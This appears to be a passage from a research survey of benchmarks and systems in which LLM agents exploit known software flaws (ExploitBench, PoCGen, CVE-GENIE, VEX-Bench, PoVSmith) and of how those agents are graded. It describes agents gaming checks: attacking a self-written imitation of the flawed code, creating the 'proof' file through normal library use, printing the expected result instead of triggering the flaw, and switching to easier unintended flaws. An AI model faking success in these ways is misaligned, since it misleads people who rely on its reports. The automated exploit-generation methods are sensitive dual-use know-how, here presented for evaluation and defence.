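The human labels also don't show how well the judges recognise a copy of a public exploit, because they covered only which flaw an attack used. ExploitGym blocks most internet access, which prevents an agent from looking one up, but a model could still reproduce one from its training data.

### Challenges that an exploit must answer afresh

Checking for a captured secret shows only whether the whole attack succeeded. Lee and Brumley divide the attack into 16 abilities in five groups and check each ability separately. The lowest group covers whether the input reached the patched function and the patched lines. The next covers whether the input triggered the flaw, which they test with three comparisons between vulnerable and fixed builds. The strictest comparison requires the vulnerable build to crash with a memory fault and the fixed build to exit normally.

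The third group contains four primitives that work inside V8's sandbox, a defense that confines memory damage to one region. They include reading and writing memory within that region. The fourth group covers reading and writing anywhere in the program's memory and finding where the program's main parts are. In the top group, the agent has to redirect the program to a chosen address and finally run its own code.

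From the third group upward, most of the checks work as challenges. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader stores a random number in memory and gives the exploit its location. The exploit must return the number. To test whether the exploit controls the program's next step, the grader picks a new address and checks that the program jumps to exactly that address. To test whether the exploit can run code, the grader requires a particular request to the operating system that contains a random value and that ordinary JavaScript cannot make.

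The grader repeats the challenges three times with different values and memory layouts, and the exploit must succeed every time. An exploit with a hard-coded address therefore fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 such submissions, and none received credit. The results are also sent through a separate channel, so an agent gains nothing by printing the expected answer.

Passing these checks is strong evidence that an exploit has the ability being tested. The checks are deliberately strict about reliability, so an exploit that works in two rounds out of three gets no credit, although it might be good enough for a real attacker. The final check also rejects attacks that run their code in one of V8's background threads or by starting an existing helper program.

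Once an agent has shown an ability, it keeps the credit for the rest of the run, even if its next submission can't repeat it. An agent could therefore demonstrate reading and writing in two separate programs without ever combining them. Lee and Brumley allow this so that agents can develop the parts of an exploit one at a time.

### Fixed checks or a judge?

Lee and Brumley object to language models as judges for several reasons. A judge may be biased or wrong, and it may grade the same attack differently on another day. Inconsistent grades matter more if developers also use the test to train models, because they make the training signal noisier. Judges are also a poor fit for intermediate stages, where an agent may claim an ability it hasn't demonstrated. A fixed check always gives the same grade for the same submission and the same random values.

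Lee and Brumley describe ExploitGym in their introduction as giving "a binary outcome as measured by LLM-as-a-judge". This is misleading, because an attack must capture the secret to succeed, and the judge can only reject attacks that have done so. Their comparison table lists both the secret and the judge, and they discuss the secret at length elsewhere.

More specifically, Lee and Brumley object that capturing the secret doesn't distinguish an attack that works only because the sandbox is off from one that would work against a real browser. They want to know how close an agent comes to the second kind, so they keep V8's normal mitigations on and grade each stage. They accept that ExploitGym's check is better for counting how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution.

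Wang and colleagues could also use the same basic idea in ExploitGym for media libraries, a JavaScript engine and an operating-system kernel. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley had to add about 1,000 lines of code to V8's command-line program, and part of their final check relies on how V8 behaves. Another engine would need its own version, which helps explain why ExploitBench has 41 flaws and ExploitGym has 898.

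Fixed checks can still pass an exploit that uses a different flaw from the intended one, which is the problem the judge was meant to solve. Lee and Brumley call their checks "aligned by design", but the upper challenges, as they describe them, test what an exploit can do and not which flaw made it possible. Old versions of V8 have other known flaws, and ExploitGym's agents often switched to a different flaw when it was easier. An ExploitBench agent might do the same and still pass.

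Running the finished exploit on the fixed build, as CyberGym does with simple inputs, would only partly show which flaw it used. If the exploit still worked, it must have used a flaw other than the patched one. But it could fail either because the patch removed the flaw it used or just because the new build arranged its memory differently.

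## How often do agents exploit known flaws in software packages?

PoCGen, a system built by Simsek and colleagues, exploited 71% of 560 known flaws in npm packages. It ran on a small, cheap model, and a stronger model has since scored higher on part of the same set. Researchers have tested packages from other registries much less, mostly in collections that also include other kinds of software.

### How PoCGen works

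In PoCGen, a fixed program controls the order of the steps, whereas Fang and colleagues' agent chose its own actions. The program calls the model when a step involves reading, guessing or writing. The model first reads the vulnerability report and classifies the flaw as one of the five types. It then ranks the package's exported functions, after which a code-analysis tool called CodeQL traces routes from them to dangerous operations.

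CodeQL's standard rules are designed to limit false alarms, so they miss some real routes from a package's functions to the dangerous operation. When they find nothing, PoCGen tries broader rules and, if those also fail, asks the model to guess which operation is dangerous. By Simsek and colleagues' figures, both sets of rules failed for about 17% of the flaws, and the model's guess let PoCGen find a route for nearly all of those. If PoCGen finds no route from any function, it doesn't write an exploit.

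Once PoCGen has a route, it puts the route into a prompt with the report, the usage examples, exploits for similar flaws and the outline of a program. The model writes an exploit, and PoCGen runs and checks it. If the exploit fails, PoCGen adds details of the run to the prompt, such as the error message, and cuts material the model has already used correctly, which keeps the prompt short. PoCGen stops when an exploit passes, or after 30 refinements, an hour, or a set amount of text.

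### Results on 560 npm flaws

The flaws come from SecBench.js, a public collection of 600 vulnerable npm packages that Bhuiyan and colleagues published in 2023. Simsek and colleagues left out packages that are no longer on npm. The remaining packages range from 1 to 892,000 lines of code, and an average of about 950 other packages depend on each.

PoCGen exploited an average of 395 of the 560 flaws over three runs, with very little variation between runs. Explode.js, the best earlier tool, exploited 182 (32%) without using a language model. It also traces the flow of data, but it then relies on symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would reach the dangerous line. It can't model what code outside the package does, and npm packages depend heavily on one another. Explode.js doesn't attempt regular-expression denial of service. Excluding those flaws,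 about 86, would raise its rate to roughly 38%.

Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose agent that works through a command line, exploited 28 of a sample of 100 flaws. It used the same model and reports as PoCGen and could take up to 30 steps. The sample had 20 flaws of each type, whereas more than half of the flaws in SecBench.js are path traversal or prototype pollution, but adjusting for this would hardly change the 28%. The same model succeeded about two and a half times as often in PoCGen, where a program planned its work and supplied the analysis.

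Mini-SWE-Agent did worst on path traversal flaws, exploiting 10% of them. PoCGen exploited over 79% of path traversal and command injection flaws, its two best types.

At least one of PoCGen's failures was caused by how it checks exploits. The package gitblame has a command injection flaw in a function that splits its input at every slash before running the command. The name of PoCGen's marker program contains a slash, so no exploit could pass the check, although SecBench.js contains a simple exploit that works.

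An attempt cost 2.5 cents on average, or about $14 for the whole set, and took 11 minutes. CodeQL took half of that time and the model only 15%.

### What the traces and examples contribute

To see which parts of PoCGen matter, Simsek and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of PoCGen | Flaws exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 395 | 71% |
| Without data-flow traces | 115 | 21% |
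| Without usage examples | 196 | 35% |
| Without exploits for similar flaws | 375 | 67% |
| Without the debugger | 377 | 67% |
| Without error messages | 376 | 67% |

The fall to 21% overstates the effect of the traces themselves. Without them, PoCGen also can't rule out functions that don't lead to the vulnerable code, or show the model the full text of the functions along the route. The 21% is lower than Mini-SWE-Agent's 28%, which suggests that PoCGen's fixed order of steps doesn't help the model without good information to work from.

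The usage examples matter because an incorrect call to the package fails before the attack begins. Removing the exploits for similar flaws lowered the success rate by only four points. Those exploits come from SecBench.js itself, which contains some near-duplicates, so they might have given answers away, but the small drop shows that this can't explain much of PoCGen's success.

Only 27% of the successful exploits worked at the first attempt, so a tester who allowed one attempt would have reported that the same model and tools exploited about 19% of all the flaws. On average, a successful exploit needed four rounds of refinement.

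### Flaws newer than the model

The flaws in SecBench.js are old and their exploits are public, so a model may remember some of the exploits. Simsek and colleagues argue that if memory explained the results, Mini-SWE-Agent would have done as well as PoCGen. This only partly addresses the concern, because an agent that remembers an attack can still fail to set it up.

A second test of PoCGen provides better evidence. It used 126 of 183 collected npm vulnerability reports, all published between January 2025 and early January 2026, well after the model's training data ended in May 2024. PoCGen exploited 76 of the 126, or 60%, so it can exploit flaws absent from the model's training data. The drop from 71% on the older set could mean that memorization helped a little there, or that recent flaws are harder to exploit.

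The researchers chose the 126 reports by hand. They dropped withdrawn reports, packages no longer on npm, and flaws in code that wasn't JavaScript. They also dropped flaws that needed a different operating system, a particular server or some other complex environment. Zhu and colleagues gave complex environments as one reason for leaving out software other than websites, and PoCGen's 60% success rate doesn't measure how well it handles them. Counting all 57 dropped reports as failures would lower the rate to 42%, but that would be too harsh because some of the packages can no longer be installed. Flaws that need complex environments may also become more common, since Afonso and colleagues found longer setups in recent npm advisories.

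The public reports for 70 of PoCGen's 76 successes already included an exploit. Simsek and colleagues describe PoCGen's input as a report without an exploit, so the model presumably didn't see those exploits. They submitted PoCGen's exploits for the other six to GitHub's advisory database, which had accepted five by the time they published. The 76 successes include the doubtful exploit for tar-fs.

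### What happens with a stronger model?

PoCGen's main results come from gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, set to "minimal" reasoning effort, so it does almost no reasoning before it answers. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do. In the original study, PoCGen's success rate stayed high with the older GPT-4o-mini, but Mini-SWE-Agent's fell by 13 points. This suggests that an agent that plans for itself depends more on the quality of its model, so it should also gain more from a better one.

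In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tested the model by giving it the patch instead of the report, because patches usually come first. Of 26,803 CVEs with a patch on GitHub, 97% had the patch before the CVE entry appeared, typically 18 days before. During that time, an attacker can study the patch while users may not know they are at risk.

The test uses 190 SecBench.js flaws that have a usable patch. In one condition, the model gets the patch, material from the package, and a simple request for an exploit. In another, the model first reconstructs a report from the patch, and PoCGen works from that report.

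The paper's own system, PoCEvolve, adds a step to either method. After repeated failures, the model compares the failed prompts and writes a better one. One example is dirty-json, a package that crafted text can stall. PoCGen's attempts included long enough text, the right pattern, or a callback function that the package requires, but no attempt had all three. PoCGen tended to lose one part when it improved another, while PoCEvolve combined all three.

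| Method, with the patch but no report | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Direct request, with PoCEvolve | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGen | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCGen, with PoCEvolve | 58.4% | 79.5% |

PoCGen does more than twice as well as a direct request with the weaker model, but worse than a direct request with Qwen3.7-Plus, a 2026 model from Alibaba. The stronger model seems able to work out most of what PoCGen used to supply, and PoCGen's fixed steps may hinder it. The most expensive combination of model and method cost 25 cents per flaw.

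These rates aren't directly comparable with the 71%. Path traversal, one of the flaw types PoCGen exploits most reliably, makes up about 30% of SecBench.js but only 10 of these 190 flaws. Tran and colleagues also counted an exploit as successful if it passed PoCGen's automatic checks. Qwen3.7-Plus is recent enough that its training data could include SecBench.js, so results on flaws newer than the model would be more convincing.

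They also found that PoCGen's check for command injection let some false exploits pass, and corrected it for all their tests. PoCGen then exploited none of the 28 command injection flaws with GPT-4o-mini and about 11% with Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with over 79% in the original study. The correction can't easily explain the whole drop, because Simsek and colleagues had also inspected their exploits by hand, and the missing reports probably account for some of it. When Tran and colleagues supplied the reports and ran GPT-4o-mini on the larger set, their figures imply a rate of 60–65% for PoCGen, so the overall result holds up fairly well under the stricter check.

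Gezgin and colleagues tested coding agents on flaws in 20 Java projects, with and without data-flow traces. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reached the real flaw in 9 projects with traces and 8 without. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5, reached it in 8 with traces and 9 without. Traces therefore made no clear difference to agents that could read the whole project, although they were essential to PoCGen's small model. Twenty projects are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with Tran's.

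The traces reduced the number of false successes. Without them, each agent appeared to succeed on 17 or 18 of the 20 projects. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, had the most apparent successes (18) and the fewest real ones (5). In some of the false successes, the agent had written an imitation of the flawed code and attacked that. In others, it had used the library normally to create the file that was supposed to prove an attack.

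### Starting from nothing but a CVE entry

CVE-GENIE, a system by Ullah and colleagues, has to build the software itself, whereas PoCGen is given an installed package. CVE-GENIE also isn't limited to one programming language. One group of agents collects and condenses the source code, patch and advisories. A second builds the software, a third writes the exploit, and a fourth writes a program that checks whether the exploit works. In the last three groups, a separate critic reviews the results and can send them back for correction. The agents run on o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025.

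The researchers ran CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each CVE got up to three runs, with a limit of $5 and 45 minutes. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of them (51%), in 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 163 of 224 flaws (73%) in libraries and frameworks but only 171 of 383 (45%) in web applications, even though researchers first chose websites because they were easier to test. One reason is that libraries are often easy to install, while a web application may need a database and several services. CVE-GENIE also has no web browser, which it would need to reproduce many web flaws. The gap therefore reflects CVE-GENIE's limits as much as differences between the two kinds of software.

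Rohlf's objection that an agent may just be copying a public exploit applies less here, because no exploit was available for 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws. But a patch can still contain a strong hint. When the researchers removed the advisory for the sqlparse flaw, the agents worked out the exploit from a test that the developer had added with the patch. With only the CVE description, they needed two runs and $4.50. Tran and colleagues found no test files in 70% of patches, so most flaws don't offer this hint.

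The count of 428 successes also depends largely on CVE-GENIE's own checks. Its agents write the check for each flaw, and its critic approves or rejects it. For example, the critic rejected an early check for sqlparse that looked only for the name of the expected error in the output, which any program could print. Ullah and colleagues examined 50 of the successes by hand, so most of the 428 have had no human review.

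The pilot on 60 CVEs shows most clearly where attempts fail. The agents set up 32 of the projects, exploited 16 and produced a valid check for 15, so 28 of the 45 failures occurred while building the software. In the main test, 198 attempts ran out of money or time. Of those that ran out of money, which were the majority, about 41% were stuck on the build and 59% on the exploit. The agents never managed to build Discourse, a forum program, because its instructions are on an external site that they couldn't open.

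A single agent running o3, with the same tools as CVE-GENIE, reproduced none of 15 CVEs. Ullah and colleagues conclude that standalone models can't reproduce CVEs, but they had picked those 15 because CVE-GENIE reproduced them in each of three runs, which guaranteed CVE-GENIE a score of 15 out of 15. The single agent also had to build the software, exploit it and write the check that the exploit worked, all in one go, so its failure is weak evidence about exploitation. Mini-SWE-Agent managed exploitation in 28% of cases with the packages already installed.

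### A similar test with GPT-4o

Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, used an older model, GPT-4o, in a single sequence of steps. The model extracts the affected versions from the CVE entry, searches the web for more details, and lists the conditions that must hold before and after the attack. It then writes one script that builds the software in containers, runs the exploit and tests the result. If there are errors, the model receives them and tries again.

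Agents reproduced 71 of 102 known vulnerabilities (CVEs) from 2020 to 2025, or 70%, at about 50 cents each. The 102 vulnerabilities covered nine programming languages, and the agents succeeded in seven of them, including Python, Rust, Go and C. Successful attempts took under four and a half minutes on average.

The 70% success rate includes 7 successes that people helped with and another 4 that they confirmed by hand. Excluding those leaves 60 automatic successes, or 59%. Public exploits existed for 48 of the 71 successes, and the system is designed to look for them, so Rohlf's objection applies to about two thirds of the successes. The researchers chose which flaws to test, and 15 of the successes are in one Python package, TensorFlow.

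Environment problems contributed to 11 of the 31 failures, 6 of which also involved faulty exploit code. Faulty code alone caused another 15. Lotfi and colleagues couldn't verify the other 5 in their containers. One of these was a flaw in the networking library libcurl that exists only when the library uses an Apple component.

A correct exploit can also fail because the environment was built wrong. This happened with a flaw in sudo, a Linux tool for running commands as an administrator. The container's Linux distribution had fixed the flaw without moving to the newer version of sudo, so the software only looked vulnerable. In another case, the CVE entry was wrong. According to the entry, a video of 346 frames would trigger a TensorFlow flaw, but this failed, and the public exploit used 519.

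Lotfi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with other models on ten CVEs, and only GPT-4o completed every step. They chose flaws that GPT-4o had already solved quickly, so the comparison favours it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to write exploit code, so the comparison doesn't measure its ability to do so.

### Which registries and flaw types remain untested?

npm is the only package registry with its own large test of how often agents exploit known flaws. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) also measures exploitation on 475 packages from SecBench.js. It then tests the latest versions of about 60,000 JavaScript and 81,000 Java packages, but there the agents have to find the flaws themselves, as they do in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*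 (2026). For known flaws in Java packages, the evidence comes from the 20 projects that Gezgin and colleagues tested.

Python's PyPI and Rust's crates.io appear only within mixed sets. Lotfi and colleagues had many successes in Python, but a fifth of all their successes come from TensorFlow, and Rust accounts for 7 of their 31 failures. Ullah and colleagues include PHP and Ruby projects but group their results by kind of project rather than by registry. None of these studies gives a usable rate for PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems, PHP's Packagist or .NET's NuGet.

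The five flaw types in SecBench.js are common in server-side JavaScript, but packages can have many others, such as failing to check a digital signature, rebuilding a harmful object from stored data, or letting one user see another's files. CVE-GENIE's set includes flaws like these, though in small numbers and across all kinds of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 7 of 8 signature flaws, 6 of 13 flaws in rebuilding stored objects, and 7 of 22 flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests.

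Packages that contain compiled C or C++ code are another gap. Many Python packages include such code, and flaws in it can corrupt memory. Most of the TensorFlow flaws are of this general kind, but Lotfi and colleagues counted a crash or a sanitizer report as success, which is a weaker result than taking control of the program.

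## Can agents tell whether a flawed library endangers the program that uses it?

Most people who have to deal with library flaws maintain a program built on other people's libraries. When they get an alert that one of those libraries has a known flaw, they have to decide whether an attacker could use it against their program. Alerting tools such as GitHub's Dependabot mainly compare package names and versions with a list of known flaws, so they raise many false alarms. An agent could instead read the program's code and work out whether the flaw endangers the program.

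### Why a flawed library often does no harm

In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 75 real cases of a program with a known flaw in one of its libraries. In 53 of them, the flaw did not affect the program. The researchers sorted these cases by four reasons the program was unaffected, adapted from VEX, a standard format for stating whether a known flaw affects a product.

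In 38 of the 53 cases, the program includes the flawed code but never calls it. Alibaba's Nacos, for example, includes a library with a known flaw, but its own code never refers to the functions that the patch changed. A program that used pantry-notes only to save notes would likewise be safe, because it would never call readNote.

The other 15 cases have one of three explanations. The program may not contain the flawed code, because the advisory covers a family of packages and the program uses only some of them. The program's configuration may block the attack, as in Apache Airflow, where a setting turns off the vulnerable feature by default. Or the attack may need an operating system, a type of hardware or an outside service that the program doesn't use.

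A program's configuration can keep an attacker from reaching a flaw, but this can be easy to overlook when the program includes the flawed code and can call it. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the database MongoDB, which includes a flawed version of the compression library Brotli. MongoDB could use Brotli to compress network messages, but its default settings list three other compression methods, so an attacker's message never reaches the flaw.

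### Reachable does not mean exploitable

Some tools check a library's name and version and also look for a chain of calls from the program to the flawed function. If they find one, they report the function as reachable. This rules out some false alarms, but a chain of calls in the code may never run in practice. In *FIKA*, Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) looked for firmer evidence in eight Java projects. The projects' own tests ran an average of 54% of the calls to outside libraries. A language model then wrote short programs to try to reach the remaining 1,465 calls, and these programs reached 609 of them. The other 856 may still be reachable, since the model could have failed to find a way.

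Even when a program does run the flawed code, an attacker may not be able to exploit it. Barsch and colleagues count a program as affected only if an attacker can control the input that reaches the flaw and the program can be in a state that triggers it. The web server nginx met both conditions when it used a version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw, because anyone who could open an encrypted connection could send the malicious message. A website that calls readNote only with names from its own numbered list would not meet the first condition.

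Shi and colleagues measured how much reachability analysis helps on their 30 cases in the Go language, seven of which were truly affected. By the published percentages, Google's OSV-Scanner flagged 29 of the 30 when it only matched versions. With reachability analysis on, it flagged 21, which reduced false alarms from 22 to 15 but missed one of the seven affected cases. Govulncheck, a similar tool, works only if the program builds, and it completed 19 of the 30 cases.

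The share of alerts that matter can be much lower than in these cases. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, add-ons that give agents instructions and code. Of 1,555 skills with a flawed library, only 47 (3.0%) had a reachable path to the flaw. In a sandbox test, attacks succeeded on 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code but on none of 14 flaws in their libraries.

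### How VEX-Bench works

Shi and colleagues searched the 100 most popular openly licensed projects on GitHub for proposed changes that mentioned a CVE and updated a library. The search produced 75 cases from 35 projects written in Go, Python and Java. The median project has about 273,000 lines of code, too many for an agent to read in full. Because someone had already reacted to a CVE in each case, a tool that matches versions would flag most of them.

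Five people with experience in software engineering and security labelled the cases, spending about 30 minutes on each. They first labelled the same 15 cases independently, and their agreement was 0.667 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they divided up further cases, and at least one other annotator reviewed each label. The reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the labels. This is reasonable agreement, but experts sometimes disagree about whether a program is affected. The annotators worked from code and advisories and did not have to carry out the attacks, so an "affected" label means that they found a plausible route to the flaw.

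The agent gets a copy of the program's source code and the CVE number, and it can search the web. It doesn't get the text of the advisory, the name of the flawed function or a map of the calls. It has ten minutes to decide whether the program is affected and, if not, to give a reason. The prompt lists 12 possible answers in a fixed order, and the agent must choose the first that applies. Only "affected" and the four reasons above are ever correct in the test. An agent that picks one of the other seven fails the case, even if the program is safe.

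### What the scores mean

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the programs are unaffected. An agent that always answered "not affected" would be right in 53 of 75 cases (70.7%) while missing every affected program. MiniMax-M2.7, the least accurate of the nine models Shi and colleagues tested, scored 71.1%.

F1 combines two other measures. Precision is the share of programs flagged as affected that really are affected, and recall is the share of affected programs that the agent flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

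F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. An agent therefore can't get a high F1 by flagging every program or almost none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged about 18 programs per run, and 16 of them were affected, so its precision was about 89%. There were 22 affected programs in total, so its recall was 73% and its F1 was about 80%.

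| Method | Affected programs found (of 22) | False alarms (of 53) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not affected" | 0 | 0 | 70.7% | 0% |
| Always "affected" | 22 | 53 | 29.3% | 45.4% |
| OSV-Scanner, matching versions | 17 | 45 | 33.3% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 2 | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 19 | 6 | 88.4% | 81.6% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the counts for the two models are averages over three runs. Both models did far better than the scanner, which had a lower F1 than flagging every program would. The small difference in F1 between the two models means little, because GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of about eight points across runs.

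Their errors differed, however. GPT-5.5 missed six of the 22 affected programs and raised two false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about three and raised six. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, but a maintainer probably wouldn't. After a miss, the maintainer closes the alert and leaves an exploitable flaw in place. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary update, which may break something, or takes up about half an hour of an expert's time. A maintainer who can update with little effort or risk should update every library, which would fix all 22 affected programs. An agent is more useful when updates are risky or there are too many alerts to check, and in those cases Claude's mix of errors is usually safer.

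The balance between real problems found and false alarms raised also depends on how many programs are affected. Suppose only 3% of 1,000 alerts were real, as in the study of skills, and the models had the same error rates as in VEX-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 would find about 26 of the 30 real problems but raise about 110 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 76% to about 19%. GPT-5.5 would find about 22 of them and raise about 37 false alarms.

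### Giving the right reason

Agents did worse when they also had to explain why a program was safe. Shi and colleagues score this with macro-F1, the plain average of the separate F1 scores for "affected" and for each of the four reasons a program can be safe. A rare reason therefore counts as much as a common one. An agent that always answered "never called" would be right in half of the cases but have a macro-F1 of about 13%.

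GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, at 73.5%. Kimi K2.6 was second at 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.1%. Claude's plain accuracy on the same answers was less than two points below GPT-5.5's, so most of the macro-F1 gap between them comes from the rare reasons. Scores on those reasons are based on very few cases. If a reason applied to only two cases, missing one would lower macro-F1 by almost seven points.

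Some of the errors are also debatable. GPT-5.5 often said that configuration blocked a flaw when the correct label was "never called". The researchers reviewed five such cases and found that both explanations fitted four of them, because the default settings kept the program from calling the flawed code. The distinction still matters to a maintainer, because a program that never calls a flawed function could become vulnerable if a developer adds a call, while one protected by a setting could become vulnerable if whoever installs it changes that setting.

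### Newer models on C and C++ programs

Barsch and colleagues tested newer models on 54 C and C++ cases. In 18, a known exploit worked through the program. In another 18, the library was flawed but the program was not affected, and in the last 18, the library had no known flaw. The agents had the source code of both the program and the library. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on affected and unaffected programs, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

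Working alone, the eight models scored between 55.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 66.7% (Alibaba's Qwen 3.8). The scores were low partly because of programs whose libraries had no known flaw. Six of the models judged about a third or fewer of these programs unaffected, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 9%. But the researchers counted the answer "potentially affected" as "affected", so agents lost points on these programs when they were merely unsure.

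Without those 18 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 71%, compared with about 88% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on VEX-Bench by the same measure. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this task, and the two sets differ in programming languages and in how the researchers chose cases. The main problem was that Claude Opus 5.5 recognised only 54% of the exploitable cases.

One cause was that the agent sometimes checked the wrong version of the source code. In nine of the 32 assessments of affected programs in a sample the researchers reviewed, it examined a newer version in which the flaw was already fixed and concluded that the program was safe. Ullah and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when they installed the latest version of a package. Neither the prompt nor the setup made the agents use the right version, so a stricter setup would probably raise the scores.

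A panel of four models, including Qwen 3.8 itself, reviewed Qwen 3.8's work, and its score rose to 81.9% on a second attempt. Some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the reviews, since the reviewers that helped most weren't the best at spotting wrong answers.

Barsch and colleagues also ran VEX-Bench's method on their cases with two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. The models found only 31% and 41% of the exploitable cases but correctly cleared at least 96% of the others. The researchers suggest that the models may have missed so many because VEX-Bench doesn't supply the library's source code. If so, the missing code may also partly explain GPT-5.5's six misses.

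### Writing a test that attacks the program

An agent can also try to prove that a program is affected. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Can ChatGPT Support Human Security Testers*, wanted such proofs because some developers distrusted reports of flawed libraries and asked for a working attack. The researchers gave GPT-4 details of the flaw, the relevant code from the program, and a test from the library's developers that triggers the flaw. They then asked it to write a similar test that triggers the flaw through the program. GPT-4 succeeded for 24 of 49 Java programs, but for none when the researchers left out the library's test.

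*Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoVSmith, which gives more of this work to an agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent first searches the program for public methods (functions that other code can call) that lead to the flawed library function. For each one, it writes a test, runs it and revises it. The agent still needs the library's example test and the name of the flawed function.

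The researchers ran PoVSmith on 33 of Zhang's 49 programs. They excluded the other 16 mostly because they couldn't compile them. PoVSmith identified 158 public methods, 152 of them correctly, and wrote a test for each correct one. Of these 152 tests, 141 compiled and 84 (55%) triggered the flaw.

Two researchers inspected every test separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. To count as a success, a test had to send the malicious input from the library's example through the program, check for the same kind of misbehaviour, and produce a log showing that it had happened. One successful test concerned dom4j, a library that accepted illegal names for parts of an XML document. The test passed such a name to a method of the program tcpser4j, which accepted it. In a failed test, the agent only checked whether the library's version number was in the vulnerable range and then reported a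 flaw, as a scanner would.

GPT-5.1, which PoVSmith uses as an automatic judge, passed 103 of the tests, but the human review found that only 69 of those had triggered the flaw. The researchers haven't yet run the tests against patched versions of the libraries, which would show more directly whether each result depends on the flaw.

For comparison, Kanchi and colleagues ran Zhang's method on one task from each of the 33 programs, using the newer GPT-5.4. Zhang's method triggered the flaw in 5 programs, while PoVSmith did so in 23 according to the paper's table and 22 according to its text. Zhang's method prompts the model for a test once and never runs it, and 18 of the 33 tests didn't compile. In the original study, people fixed small compilation errors by hand, but Kanchi and colleagues did not. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much an agent gains from running and correcting its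 own code.

PoVSmith's success also varied with the type of flaw. It triggered 10 of the 13 flaws that expose files in the wrong folder and half of the 60 that make a program hang or crash, but only 3 of the 30 that let an attacker run code. Its success rate on this last group, the most dangerous, was far below its overall 55%.

### Judging and demonstrating

PoVSmith's 55% and the VEX-Bench scores measure different abilities. For PoVSmith, Zhang and colleagues chose programs that call the flawed function and that they considered affected, and they switched a few of these to a vulnerable version of the library themselves. Most programs in VEX-Bench are safe, and the agent gets credit for recognising that.

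A working attack is strong evidence that a program is affected, but an agent can't show that a program is safe just by failing to attack it, since failure is weak evidence. In 37 of PoVSmith's failures, the test ran and the program behaved as if it had no flaw. Kanchi and colleagues think the program's developers may have added their own protection, or the program may not use the library in an exploitable way. The agent never reached either conclusion and kept trying to write an attack. If all 37 attacks were impossible, PoVSmith succeeded in 84 of the 115 remaining tasks, or 73%.

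The tests also don't show whether an outsider could carry out the attack. Kanchi and colleagues assume that attackers can call a program's public methods directly. In Java, "public" only means that other code may call the method, and the text passed to it could come from a stranger on the internet or from the program's owner. The test for tcpser4j shows that the program passes an illegal name to dom4j, but not who can supply that name. An agent in VEX-Bench has to consider this, because its instructions require a route from something an attacker can influence, such as network input or an uploaded file.

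Barsch and colleagues asked their agents to decide whether each program was affected and, if so, to prove it with a working example of the attack (a proof of concept). In the sample they reviewed, the agents supplied a proof of concept for all 18 "affected" verdicts, but only one of these, by Qwen 3.8, ran against the program itself and triggered the flaw. Most of the others tested only a fragment of the attack, and one merely printed the result that a successful attack would have produced.

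## How often can agents trigger known flaws in C and C++ libraries?

In Barsch and colleagues' tests, agents rarely got an attack to run through a real program that used the flawed library. Many C and C++ libraries can also be called from a small test program, which is much simpler than a real one. Researchers have used these programs to evaluate agents on more than a thousand flaws at once. On the largest such test, the best score by a single model rose from 12% in June 2025 to 86% in September 2026.

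### Fuzzing and its drivers

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures, usually with a sanitizer on. To fuzz a library, someone must first write a driver (or harness), a small program that passes a block of bytes to the library. If pantry-notes were written in C, its driver might create a notes folder with an index file and then pass each random input to readNote as the note's name.

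A driver calls the library, so the tester doesn't have to find a downstream program that does, and the agent doesn't have to write one. Every agent also attacks through the same entry point.

OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that supplied CyberGym's flaws, has run such drivers since 2016. It has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Wang and colleagues. It saves the input that triggered each flaw and reruns that input until the developers fix the flaw. Its archive therefore contains a driver, a working input, and the code before and after the patch, which is almost everything a test needs.

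Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws from ARVO, an earlier collection that made OSS-Fuzz flaws easy to rebuild. They gathered the other 139 themselves, and those are more recent. The flaws come from 188 projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. The median task has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines.

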